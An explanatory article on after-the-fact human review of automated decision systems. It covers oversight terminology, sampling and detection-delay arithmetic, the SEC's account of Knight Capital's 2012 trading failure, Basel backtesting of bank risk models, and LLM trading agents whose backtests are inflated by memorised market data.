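# Human-behind-the-loop oversight: reviewing what AI systems did after they have done it

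## What after-the-fact review is and what its delay costs

In human-behind-the-loop oversight, or after-the-fact review, an automated system makes and carries out decisions on its own, and people examine them afterward. For example, auditors go through the trades that a computer placed the day before, and officials recheck letters that a benefits program has already sent. Reviewers try to find faults so that engineers can correct the system, and to establish which person or organisation is responsible for the results. They cannot stop the decisions they review, so a wrong decision starts to cause harm before anyone looks at it, and the system keeps making similar ones until someone notices and repairs the fault.

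Organisations accept this in large part because of volume. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions a day and a person needs two minutes to check one. Checking them all would take 333 hours, a full day's work for about 42 people. Checking 200 would take one person a little under seven hours. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), having a person approve every decision is the strongest form of human involvement but also the slowest, and it decays into rubber-stamping when cases come too fast.

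### Where a person can stand in the cycle

In an undated article for people who design AI systems, the software company Red Hat describes such a system's work as a repeating cycle of four steps. The system takes in data about a situation, decides what to do, acts, and gets feedback on how the action turned out. This cycle is the "loop" in the phrases that follow.

At a bank that uses a program to catch card fraud, for example, people work before the loop when they choose the past payments the program learns from and set the level of suspicion at which it may block a card. A person is in the loop if an employee must approve each block the program proposes before it takes effect. A person is on the loop if the program blocks cards by itself while an employee watches on a screen and can stop it. A person behind the loop opens the records the next morning, after shops have already turned customers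 away, and works out which blocks were wrong.

Red Hat defines human-behind-the-loop oversight as analysis of a system's outputs after the loop completes, with the system fully autonomous in the meantime. Its examples are audits of automated financial trades, reviews of AI-generated reports in qualitative research, and analysis of what AI cybersecurity agents did during an event. The term is one of ten labels in a scheme that also places people above, over, around and out of the loop. Red Hat proposes the scheme as a way to sort these arrangements and gives no evidence on how well any of them works.

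Few other writers use the term, and it has no standard definition. Related labels also vary in meaning. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a person "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance, which is close to what Red Hat means by "behind", but in *Enhancing transparency in AI-powered customer engagement* (2024), the phrase describes someone who can override a decision. Asking when the person acts and what they can still change is safer than relying on the labels. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) similarly recommends that an audit distinguish between people who only look at what a system has done, people who can step in while it runs, and people who have the final say on what it does.

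The idea of reviewing automated decisions afterwards is older than the term "human-behind-the-loop". *AI outlook Europe initiates AI regulation introducing the principle of trustworthy AI* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2020), a law-firm summary of that year's European Commission white paper, describes options ranging from human review before a decision takes effect to intervention in real time or afterwards. The European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) names audits after the decision as one stage at which human judgement can help, but concentrates on live supervision because an operator can still step in before the output takes effect.

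### Control, oversight and the missing loop

Laws and standards often call for "human oversight" without distinguishing it from control. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) try to separate the two. They define control as operational action taken before or during a system's operation to prevent failures, such as programming limits into the system or requiring an employee's approval. Oversight happens after the event or through policy and governance, and it detects failures, repairs them, or gives managers a reason to avoid the next one. The distinction comes partly from research on company boards, where control means being able to start, constrain or end an action, and oversight means watching what others do without doing it oneself.

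Timing alone does not separate oversight from control. Testers who attack a system before its release to find its weaknesses are doing oversight, in this vocabulary, but they prevent a failure only if someone then uses a control to fix what they found. Review after the event is also oversight, and Manheim and Homewood distinguish two uses for it. Sometimes it remedies the harm, as when a bank catches a fraudulent transfer in time to reverse it. More often the harm remains, and the review helps by giving management an incentive to reduce risks beforehand, helping the organisation avoid a repeat, and warning other firms. Manheim and Homewood consider such methods insufficient for preventing a loss of control over AI systems, especially where accidents can kill.

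Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, classify human involvement while a system is in service by its causal role. A human is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution, and on the loop if the process produces decisions by default but the person can redirect it. Under this scheme, a reviewer who reads daily logs or does weekly audits is still on the loop, in a form that Baum and Laux call asynchronous. Such a reviewer can change what the system does next by adjusting settings or ordering retraining (fitting the model again on newer data), but cannot change a decision already made.

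They treat after-the-fact auditing as a separate subject, outside their focus. Their asynchronous class therefore covers regular review that feeds back into a running system, and it would be a stretch to apply it to an inquiry into a system its owner has switched off.

The same weekly audit is therefore oversight after the event for one pair of authors and a delayed kind of on-the-loop involvement for the other. The difference has little practical importance, since both pairs accept that the auditor cannot prevent the decisions under audit. Baum and Laux add a good test for borderline cases, which is whether the reviewer can still change a decision before it takes effect, however much time has passed. If a bank holds a day's loan decisions overnight and releases them only when an employee has read them, the review is slow but not after the fact, because the employee can still change them.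 Manheim and Homewood show why a test is needed with the example of a factory line on which an inspector rejects faulty products. Managers can describe the inspector as part of one system, which would make this a human in the loop, or as a separate check on the machine's finished output, which would make it oversight.

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object that most deployed decision systems have no loop for a human to be in. In a robotic loop, information flows from sensors to a controller, instructions flow from the controller to the motors, and the path returns to the sensors. But when a program refuses a loan, no information about the consequences routinely comes back to it. They argue that calling such a system "human in the loop" suggests safety without describing any mechanism, much as greenwashing suggests care for the environment. They allow one exception,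 interactive machine learning, in which people's feedback trains the system, but add that nobody designed that loop to provide oversight.

The objection applies particularly to after-the-fact review because feedback, the fourth step of Red Hat's cycle, is often missing. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) does model oversight as a loop, in which people monitor a system, assess the risk, decide, intervene and then watch the effect, but this loop runs through an organisation rather than through the software. In its example of a hospital that uses AI to look for bleeding in brain scans, a senior radiologist audits past diagnoses, a safety officer watches for drift (a change in the patients or the data that makes the model less accurate), and a committee can restrict the tool to certain groups of patients. If the committee lost that power, the audits would continue but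 the tool would not change. The loop exists only if somebody has the job of carrying findings back to the system and the authority to change it.

### The steps of a review

No standard procedure exists for after-the-fact review. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops in 2025 on monitoring AI systems in use. Workshop participants and researchers writing on the subject repeatedly asked for more guidance on methods (NIST, 2026). The sequence below is based on what a reviewer needs to know at each point.

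After-the-fact review depends on a log, kept from before anything goes wrong, of a system's inputs, outputs and actions. The EU's AI Act requires some of this record-keeping. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that reviewers need a record of the system's actions, not only its predictions. A stored fraud score of 0.91, for example, does not show whether the program blocked the card, for how long, or under which version of the software. Reviewers also lose time when the relevant entries are spread across several unconnected systems.

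Then someone has to choose which cases to review. A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of how often the system errs. Complaints lead reviewers to errors faster, but only to those that people notice and resent. For example, customers will call if a bank wrongly blocks their cards, but a thief won't report a payment the bank should have stopped. Reviewers can also pick the cases with the largest sums or the strangest inputs. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of the literature on running machine-learning systems, lists which cases to put first, who should review them and how to settle disagreements as open questions.

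To judge a decision, the reviewer needs ground truth, meaning the correct answer or the real outcome. For a blocked card, getting it may take one phone call. For a payment that the program let through, it may take weeks, until the customer reads a statement and disputes the charge. For a refused loan, it is never available, because nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid. A system can even produce data that appear to confirm its own mistakes. Manheim and Homewood cite predictive policing, in which officers patrol where the program sends them and record the offences they find there, making its predictions look correct. Where ground truth depends on judgement, reviewers may also disagree about what counts as correct, so it helps to write down the standard first and have two people review some of the same cases.

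The reviewer should now judge the outcome and the method separately. A bad method can produce a good outcome through luck or because most cases are easy. Suppose one card payment in 200 is fraudulent. A program that approved every payment without examining any of them would be right 99.5% of the time, but its correct approvals would be no evidence that it can recognise fraud. A sound method can also produce bad outcomes. A lender that correctly puts a borrower's risk of default at 3%, and lends to 100 such people, should expect about three of them to default.

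To judge the system's method, a reviewer asks what information the system had at the time, whether it used the relevant parts, and whether the same procedure would do well over many similar cases. This is hard because people who know how a case ended tend to overestimate how foreseeable the ending was. Reviewers also need to read cases that ended well. If they open only the files with bad outcomes, they will miss reckless decisions that happened to turn out well, even though the same fault will cause harm in later cases.

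Once reviewers find a wrong decision or a bad method, they look for the root cause, the underlying fault that somebody must fix to stop the failure from recurring. The trigger, the event that set off the failure, is usually easier to see. Suppose a supermarket chain changes the name under which it bills, and the fraud program blocks thousands of its customers. The name change is the trigger, but the root cause is that the program treats any unfamiliar name as suspect. If staff only add the new name to a list of trusted shops, the complaints will end, but the problem will return when another chain changes its name. Manheim and Homewood list misdiagnosing the root cause among the ways this kind of review fails, along with internal pressure and worries about liability, both of which give people reasons to settle for the trigger.

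To repair the system, engineers may correct the code, restore an earlier version (a rollback), retrain the model, or fine-tune it (train it further on selected examples). Managers may write a new rule or narrow the set of cases the system handles. Gaube and colleagues add that the right intervention may be to change the task, the staff or the way the organisation divides the work, rather than the software. None of these changes reverses the decisions the system has already made. Someone still has to unblock the cards and write to the customers, and an organisation can easily repair the system and forget to do this.

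Last, reviewers check the change. They can run the new version on logged cases (one meaning of "backtest") to see whether it now gets them right. Success proves little if engineers used the same cases to make the repair, so reviewers also need cases the engineers have not seen. Later, they need a fresh sample of live decisions, which may reveal new errors that the repair introduced.

### What a sample finds and what delay costs

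Return to the system that makes 10,000 decisions a day, and let 0.5% of them be wrong. That is 50 wrong decisions daily. A reviewer who draws one decision at random has a 0.995 chance of drawing a correct one. The chance that 200 independent draws all come up correct is 0.995 multiplied by itself 200 times, or about 0.37, which leaves a 63% chance that the sample contains at least one error. In general, with error rate p and sample size n:

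chance of at least one error in the sample = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The reviewer needs to check 598 decisions to raise that chance to 95%. Dividing three by the error rate gives a close approximation, here 600. Similarly, if a sample contains no errors, dividing three by its size gives an approximate upper limit on the error rate. If 200 decisions turn out clean, the reviewer can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1.5%, which in this system would mean 150 wrong decisions a day. The reviewer would learn little more about the rate from finding one error among the 200, because that result is compatible with any rate from roughly 0.01% to 2.8%.

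The second formula concerns time. Detection delay is the time between a system's first wrong action and the moment someone responsible recognises it, and the repair takes further time. With N decisions a day, error rate p, and T days from the first wrong action to the working repair:

wrong decisions that stand = N × p × T

If a system makes 10,000 decisions a day with an error rate of 0.5%, and detecting and repairing the fault takes ten days, it makes 10,000 × 0.005 × 10 = 500 errors. The total is proportional to each of the three quantities, so halving the delay prevents as many errors as halving the error rate. A trading system with the same error rate that makes 10,000 decisions a minute makes 500 errors in ten minutes. CFA Institute, the investment profession's membership body, says most governance frameworks rely on surveillance after the trade to detect problems, while AI agents may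 carry out thousands of small decisions at machine speed.

Sampling shortens the delay but leads to the correction of very few individual decisions. Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying coverage, detection and remediation as a rough measure when an organisation has nothing better. If reviewers read 2% of decisions, recognise half of the errors they read, and put right 90% of those, they correct 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.9%, of all wrong decisions. This system wrongs 50 people each day, so reviewers would correct fewer than one of those decisions a day. Sampling is worthwhile only if reviewers can use the errors they find to identify the fault behind the others, and if someone then goes back through the log to find the rest of the people affected.

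Both formulas mislead when errors are rare and severe. If one decision in 100,000 is catastrophic, this system makes one every ten days. A random sample of 600 decisions then has a 0.6% chance of including one, and a 95% chance would require sampling about 300,000 decisions, a month's entire output. Random sampling is therefore unsuitable for finding these errors, and reviewers need alarms, reports from the people affected, and a rule that they read every case of the dangerous kind. The delay formula misleads because it counts all errors equally. A bank can undo 500 blocked cards, but the harm from a single missed brain haemorrhage may be irreversible on the day it happens.

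Errors also come in clusters. If all 500 errors in a ten-day period fall on one day, the average rate is still 0.5%, but reviewers who sample on any other day will find nothing. On the bad day, when 5% of decisions are wrong, a sample of 200 is almost certain to contain an error. Clustering within a day does not harm a sample of individual decisions drawn from the whole day's output, but it makes a sample less reliable if reviewers save time by pulling a single batch or branch office, because decisions in a batch tend to be right or wrong together. Reviewers who correctly suspect where the errors are can check fewer decisions. If all 50 daily errors are among the 500 decisions about one type of customer, checking 29 of those decisions gives a 95% chance of finding an error. The error rate in the delay formula should be the rate during the fault, not last month's average. A bad update that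 makes 20% of decisions wrong leaves 2,000 wrong decisions a day uncorrected.

The sampling formula, finally, gives the chance that an error is in the pile, and someone still has to recognise it. If reviewers catch only a share s of the errors they read, p × s takes the place of p. The cost is considerable:

| Decisions in the sample | Chance of catching an error if reviewers miss none | Chance if reviewers miss half |
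|---|---|---|
| 200 | 63% | 39% |
| 600 | 95% | 78% |
| 1,200 | 99.8% | 95% |

Reviewers also object to decisions that were correct. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal-detection task, in which a person gathers cues until they seem strong enough to justify stepping in. A reviewer who wrongly objects to just 2% of correct decisions will raise about four false alarms in a sample of 200 that contains, on average, one real error, and engineers may soon stop taking the alarms seriously. Manheim and Homewood observe that further review helps when reviewers are merely fallible, but not when they lack the understanding to recognise a given type of failure. For that type, s is zero, so reading more decisions does not raise the chance of catching an error.

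## Knight Capital's trading failure of 2012

Knight Capital was an American trading firm that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, it sent the market large numbers of orders that nobody had intended, and within about 45 minutes it had built up positions that cost it more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, reconstructed the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled its case against the firm. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

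### The missed server

The fault was in SMARS, the router that Knight used to send orders to the market. SMARS split customers' orders, which the SEC calls parent orders, into smaller "child" orders for exchanges and other trading venues. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares and no venue was offering that many at once, SMARS could send ten orders for 100 shares each to venues where shares were for sale.

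Until 2003, Knight used a function in the router called Power Peg. It counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped sending child orders once the parent order was complete. Knight then stopped using Power Peg but left the code on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counting step to an earlier point in the router's code and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. The change meant that if anything activated Power Peg, it would keep sending child orders after the parent order was complete.

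In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. It wrote new code for SMARS to replace Power Peg, and reused the yes-or-no flag that had once switched Power Peg on. Setting the flag to "yes" would start the new function on servers with the new code, but it would start Power Peg on any server that still had the old code.

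Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, and a technician failed to copy it to one of the eight SMARS servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

The first signs appeared at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, when SMARS began processing orders for pre-market trading. Before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 automatic e-mails that referred to SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not usually read them when they arrived. Knight therefore had a record identifying the faulty function almost an hour and a half before the losses began, but no one was responsible for reading it. Staff also did not use the e-mails when they searched for the cause after the opening.

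### Forty-five minutes of trading

When the market opened, seven servers processed the new orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg and sent child orders continuously. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this information to SMARS.

While trying to fill 212 customer orders, the router, SMARS, sent millions of orders into the market. According to the SEC's order, these led to 4 million executions, or completed trades, an average of almost 19,000 for each customer order. The accompanying press release (SEC, 2013) instead gives more than 4 million as the number of orders sent. Knight traded more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. It ended up owning about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it did not own and would have to buy back.

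Trading on this scale moved prices. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading volume while the price moved by over 10%. *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (Wagner, 2012) reports that shares in Wizzard Software, a small company, rose from $3.50 at the previous night's close to above $14.

None of Knight's controls could stop the erroneous orders. Most controls checked orders before they reached SMARS, and nothing compared the orders leaving SMARS with those that had entered it. A price cap did not apply to orders that customers had placed in advance for the opening auction, including these 212. The unwanted shares collected in an internal account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order.

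Senior staff saw the position grow from the start on a monitoring tool called PMON. The tool gave no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so users had to know them already. It also lagged during heavy trading and showed wrong figures. The staff were formally on the loop, but they had no ready way to intervene, and for 45 minutes they could do little more than a reviewer reading the log the next day.

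### Why staff could not stop it in time

People noticed the problem quickly. *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No ‘Off’ Switch* (Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, 2012) reports that, according to the head of the New York Stock Exchange, the exchange contacted Knight "within minutes" of the opening. Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012) quotes a press account, based on unnamed sources, that puts the first call at about 9:35. If that is right, people knew something was wrong for roughly 40 of the 45 minutes.

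Knight's staff looked for the cause while the router kept trading. The account that held the unwanted shares also held positions from other sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones were coming from. The software that had gone into service that morning seemed the likely cause, so in one attempted repair Knight removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This made the problem worse, because the earlier version contained Power Peg and customers' orders still carried the flag that activated it. These servers then began making the same kind of unwanted trades as the eighth.

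Undoing the update was a reasonable guess based on incomplete information, because the trouble had started on the day of the update and undoing an update usually helps. Comparing the eight servers would probably have shown that only the one without the new code was misbehaving, but that would have taken time, and SMARS was completing about 1,500 trades a second.

Knight's staff could have stopped the router before they knew what was wrong with it. If they had disconnected SMARS from the market at 9:35, the erroneous orders would have ended then, and they could have looked for the cause afterward. Traders told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that firms like Knight normally have a single command that halts trading, and one former high-speed trader said that even a minute or two of delay would have surprised him. Disconnecting SMARS would also have interrupted legitimate orders, and the system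 handled at least 1% of all trading in US-listed shares. Staff have a reason to hesitate over such a step unless someone has told them beforehand when to take it. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for such incidents and faulted it for giving its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect.

### What each minute cost

Knight lost $460 million in 45 minutes, an average of about $10.2 million a minute. At that rate, a halt at 9:35 would have limited the loss to about $51 million.

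The true figure for the first five minutes was probably lower, because the pace of trading was uneven. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues report that volume on the exchange was 12% above the average of the previous seven days in the first minute and 116% above it by the third. At the peak, at 9:58, volume was about six times that average. The average loss rate therefore understates what delay cost in the middle of the event, when staff were still searching.

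Knight built up a position of about $6.65 billion during the 45 minutes. It lost around 7% of that sum, but the loss depended on the prices at which it could get out and did not simply accumulate minute by minute. Popper (2012) explains in *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* that Knight's own purchases had pushed many prices up, and that it appears to have lost the money when it sold the shares back at lower prices. For the stocks it had sold short, the same process would have run in reverse. Goldman Sachs agreed to take over shares that Knight had accumulated, but at a discount. The exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, according to IEEE Spectrum's *“Technology Issue” Roils Stock Market*, so cancellation was hardly an option. Knight first put the loss at $440 million. Its third-quarter results gave $461.1 million, which included related costs from the following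 weeks.

SMARS followed fixed instructions that programmers had written, and the failure did not involve machine learning. The case is still relevant to AI systems because the damage came from a program that could act without approval, faster than people could work out what it was doing. The SEC notes that the speed of automated trading can turn a manageable error into an extreme event. A failure in a trained model would be even harder to diagnose, because investigators can seldom trace it to something as specific as the section of code that someone at Knight had moved in 2005.

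Financial regulators are now considering the same problem for AI agents. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* reports a 2026 speech in which Sarah Breeden, the bank's deputy governor, said that relying on a human in the loop for every action an agent takes "is unlikely to be realistic". The bank is considering whether markets need switches that would limit or stop trading if faulty models cause a collapse.

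### What Knight's earlier reviews had missed

Knight was already legally required to review its controls. The market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010, applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange. It requires them to have controls that act before a trade, rejecting any order that would take the firm over a preset credit or capital limit or that looks like a duplicate (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011). At least once a year, brokers must also review their trading activity to confirm that the controls work, following written procedures and keeping a record of the review. The chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place.

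Knight began its first assessment before the rule took effect in July 2011. Staff mostly listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that these worked as designed. They concluded that Knight complied. They did not ask what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, or whether PMON could stop an order. Because a review of this kind checks only existing controls, it can find broken ones but cannot show that others are missing.

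Later reviews had the same gap. Some reviewers thought the written procedures required them to evaluate the controls, while others thought they only had to identify them. The list was incomplete, so reviewers spent much of their time correcting it before they could evaluate anything. It omitted one trading desk until July 2012, although that desk had made erroneous trades in the preceding months.

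In March 2012 Knight's chief executive signed the yearly certification. The law required him to certify that Knight's controls complied with the rule, but the document stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error and that he had believed he was certifying compliance. Eight senior employees had signed a supporting report with a similar error. The SEC order does not indicate that any of the nine noticed the errors.

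The SEC says that several earlier incidents gave Knight an opportunity to examine its controls as a whole. In one of them, Knight used test data to rehearse disaster recovery on a weekend in October 2011. On Monday morning the same trading desk mistakenly kept using the test data, and its system offered to buy and sell real shares at prices based on it. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million.

Knight responded by restricting the system to market hours, making it stop quoting after a trade, and adding a check of the test data to its disaster-recovery checklist. These changes made the same desk less likely to repeat the mistake. The SEC concluded that Knight had "reacted to prior events too narrowly" and had not adequately considered their root causes.

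A root-cause review would have asked why test data was in use on Monday, and also why nothing between the faulty system and the exchange had stopped the bad quotes. The second question would have led reviewers to the controls that Knight lacked in August 2012: a check on orders as they left the firm and a firm-wide limit that automatically blocked trading. Knight knew how to build something similar, since some strategies in one of its trading groups shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit and loss limits.

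Such a review would probably not have found Power Peg or prevented the technician's mistake, but it could have greatly reduced the resulting loss. Knight's unwanted position grew by an average of about $148 million a minute. An automatic limit of $100 million would have stopped trading at that pace after about 40 seconds. If Knight had then lost the same 7% on the smaller position, its loss would have been about $7 million, close to what it lost in October 2011.

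Much of the SEC's criticism, though written with hindsight, would have held before the disaster. The market access rule already called for automatic capital limits and controls that reject duplicate orders, and an ordinary comparison of Knight's systems with the rule would have shown that SMARS had neither. The claim that Knight should have foreseen trouble from nine-year-old unused code is weaker. The SEC says only that a written procedure for retesting the code in 2005 could have revealed the defect, and that a simple double-check of the 2012 installation could have caught the missed server.

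### The penalty and the consultant

The SEC issued its order on 16 October 2013, more than 14 months after the failure, in its first enforcement action under the market access rule. Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, about 2.6% of its losses from the failure. It also had to hire an independent consultant to review how it developed and installed software, how its routers and capital limits worked, and how it responded to incidents.

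Under the terms, Knight could propose an alternative to a recommendation it considered impractical, but if the two sides failed to agree, it had to adopt the consultant's version. The consultant then had to certify that Knight had made the changes and, within a further 180 days, complete a second review of how they were working. The consultant had some protection from pressure within the firm, because Knight could not dismiss the consultant without permission from SEC staff and the consultant could not take other work from Knight for two years after the engagement ended.

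By the time the consultant arrived, the review could do little for the people who had owned Knight when it made the mistakes, because they had long since borne the losses. In a filing of 9 August 2012, reproduced in Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Group Calls In Consultants To Review Systems* (2012), Knight said there had been "substantial doubt" about its ability to stay in business. It survived by selling investors $400 million of preferred shares, which they could convert into about 73% of its common stock. Gandel's *Trading plummets at Knight Capital* (2012) reported that trading on Knight Match, a system popular with high-frequency traders, fell 44% from July to August. In July 2013, three months before the order, Knight's parent company combined with another trading firm, GETCO.

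The SEC found that some market participants got worse prices that morning because of Knight's trades, while others got better ones. The order also provided no compensation for anyone who had traded at the distorted prices, and the penalty went to the US Treasury.

The investigation was more useful to other firms. *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, by the law firm WilmerHale, advised all brokers with market access to read the order and consider whether they had the same deficiencies, because the SEC had issued no formal guidance on the rule. FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, now asks brokers whether they test their controls for effectiveness, a question Knight's early reviewers had largely passed over. Its *Market Access Rule* also covers whether the tests check that each type of control suits the firm's business, and how the firm uses the results in the chief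 executive's yearly certification.

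## Routine review at trading firms and the Two Sigma case

The New York Stock Exchange telephoned Knight Capital, but on most days no exchange has reason to call a trading firm. A program may still pay slightly too much for every share it buys, or a bank's risk model may understate how much the bank could lose. Reviewers look for such faults by comparing a program's prices with other prices in the market, a bank's losses with its model's predictions, or a strategy's live returns with its returns on past data. Depending on the comparison, a fault can take anywhere from days to decades to show. At the investment firm Two Sigma, an employee altered live trading models, and the firm took well over a year to find out.

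### Execution prices

Suppose a fund decides to buy 10,000 shares when the price is $50.00, and its program pays an average of $50.20. The purchase costs $2,000 more than it would have at the starting price. The program may have pushed the price up by buying too fast, or the price may have been rising anyway.

To allow for the market, a reviewer can use a second benchmark, the volume-weighted average price, which is the average price of all the shares of that stock traded over the same period. Its weakness is that it includes the fund's own trades. If the program accounted for 60% of the volume at $50.20 and everyone else traded at $50.00, the average is $50.12, and the program appears to have overpaid by 8 cents instead of 20. This benchmark would have made Knight's prices look better than they were in the stocks where its own orders dominated trading.

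A reviewer can learn little from a single order, because prices also move for reasons unrelated to the program. Suppose these movements typically shift the result of an order by 0.5% in either direction, while a fault in the program costs 0.02% per order. The typical error in the average over n unrelated orders is 0.5% divided by the square root of n, so the reviewer needs about 2,500 orders before the cost of the fault is twice the error. Orders in the same stock on the same morning are related, so the real number is higher, but a busy program can still place enough orders within days or weeks.

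### Losses against predictions

Reviewers of a bank's risk model get evidence much more slowly, at one observation a day. The model estimates the daily trading loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days. It is a statistical model, not AI, but regulators' tests of it show how much anyone can learn about an automated prediction from a year of outcomes.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Internal models approach*, an international standard for bank regulators, requires banks that use such models to backtest them by comparing their predictions with what happened. The bank counts the days in the past 250 on which its loss exceeded the limit the model predicted. If the model is correct, there should be about 2.5 such days.

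The bank counts excesses twice, once using actual results and once using hypothetical ones, and the higher count applies. The actual result includes trades that staff made during the day, while the hypothetical result shows what the previous evening's positions would have gained or lost if left unchanged. If only the actual loss exceeds the limit, traders probably took on risk during the day that the model could not have measured. A day for which the bank cannot produce a figure also counts as an excess, so a bank cannot lower its count by omitting a figure.

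Zero to four excesses put the model in a green zone, five to nine in an amber zone, and ten or more in a red zone. The zone affects a multiplier used to calculate how much capital the bank must hold to absorb losses. The multiplier is 1.50 in the green zone, rises from 1.70 to 1.92 across the amber zone, and is 2.00 in the red zone. In the red zone, the supervisor may also forbid the bank to use the model.

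The fifth excess therefore raises the multiplier by about 13%. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* explains the reasoning. Five excesses in 250 days suggest that the limit covers only 98% of days. If daily results follow a normal distribution, a 99% limit is about 1.14 times as large as a 98% limit, so the extra capital roughly makes up the difference.

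If p is the true share of days on which losses exceed the limit, and the days are independent, then:

chance of exactly k excesses = C(250, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(250 − k)

C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. For a correct model, with p at 1%, the chances of zero, one, two, three and four excesses are 8.1%, 20.5%, 25.7%, 21.5% and 13.4%. They add up to 89.2%, the chance that a correct model stays green. The Committee's figures for less accurate models give the following results:

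| True share of days with a loss above the limit | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (correct model) | 89.2% | 10.8% | under 0.1% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 4% | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A supervisor who rejected every model with five or more excesses would reject about 11% of correct models and still accept about 13% of models whose limit fails on 3% of days. Raising the cut-off to seven would reduce wrongful rejections to 1.4% but increase wrongful acceptances to 37.5%. No single cut-off keeps both errors low, so the Committee created the amber zone, in which the supervisor should encourage the bank to supply more information about its model before taking action.

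The test is also slow. If losses start to exceed a model's limit on 3% of days, five new excesses will take an average of 167 trading days (5 ÷ 0.03), or about eight months. In real markets, large losses tend to cluster, so a poor model can go unnoticed through a quiet year, and a correct one can turn amber in a single bad month. The test also counts a loss one dollar above the limit the same as a loss ten times the limit.

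Two further requirements make up for some of this. The bank must explain every excess in writing, so somebody has to examine the individual days. Each trading desk must also pass the Committee's profit and loss attribution test. Every day the bank uses the desk's risk model to calculate what the desk should have gained or lost, given how markets moved, and compares this with the hypothetical result. For a green rating, the rank correlation between the two series over 250 days must be above 0.80, and a measure of the difference between their distributions must be below 0.09. If the correlation falls below 0.70 or the second measure rises above 0.12, the desk has to stop using its own model to calculate capital.

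The attribution test checks the model's method. Suppose a desk holds Japanese shares and its model leaves out the exchange rate. In a calm year, the desk's losses may never exceed the limit, so counting excesses would not reveal the problem. The attribution test still can, because the model's daily figures won't track the desk's results when the yen moves.

### Live results against past data

The word "backtest" can also mean a trial of a trading strategy on past data. Firms run these trials before they use a strategy, and reviewers later compare live returns with the trial results. If the live returns are lower, markets may have changed, or the trial may have overstated the strategy's returns. The second explanation is a serious possibility for strategies built on large language models, because the model's training text may include accounts of what the market did in the period covered by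 the past data.

In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this effect. They ran five published trading agents on OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023, and had them trade Nasdaq-100 stocks in two six-month periods, one in the middle of 2021 and one in the second half of 2024. The training data could have covered the first period but not the second. The market rose by similar amounts in both, 13.79% and 13.35%, so general market movement would not explain a difference in the agents' returns.

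The total returns of all five were 50% to 72% lower in the later period. Their Sharpe ratios, which divide the return above that of a risk-free investment by how much returns fluctuate, fell by 51% to 62%.

Other experiments in the study make memory a plausible cause. Li and colleagues asked three language models 2,000 questions about market events between January 2022 and June 2023. Average accuracy ranged from 85% on share prices to 93% on how stocks had reacted to particular events. They also gave the agents false information, for example by removing earnings reports or replacing price histories with random ones, and between 69% and 82% of predictions stayed the same. The unchanged predictions are weaker evidence of memory than they look, because an agent choosing among buying, selling and holding may repeat its choice for other reasons.

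The study's results do not support its strongest claim, that returns collapse to "a statistical zero" once a model can no longer remember the answers. A return that falls by 72% is still positive. In a later experiment in the same study, covering July 2024 to June 2025, one of the five agents beat buying and holding on all six assets tested, including Apple shares and bitcoin. Two six-month periods with similar market returns can also differ in other ways, such as which stocks led the rise. Li and colleagues were promoting their own rival method, and they tested the later period by replaying recorded prices, not by trading live.

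The findings still matter for how a firm responds to disappointing live returns. Retraining on recent data is a natural fix if markets have changed. Li and colleagues fine-tuned two smaller models on financial data that included the test period. One model's accuracy on that period rose from 52% to 72%, but its accuracy on unseen data fell by about a fifth. A reviewer who tested the retrained model only on data it had already seen would have approved a model that had become less accurate on new data.

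Timing errors, like memory, can inflate a trial's results. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested a simple rule that bought a stock after good earnings news and bet against it after bad news. When the trial matched headlines to prices by calendar date, the rule earned 0.32% per trade. When the trial released each headline at the minute of publication and traded at the next opening, the rule lost 0.067%. The difference came from 178 headlines published after the market closed, which the first version used as if they had been available before the close. A reviewer cannot detect such an error from the return alone and has to check how the trial handles time.

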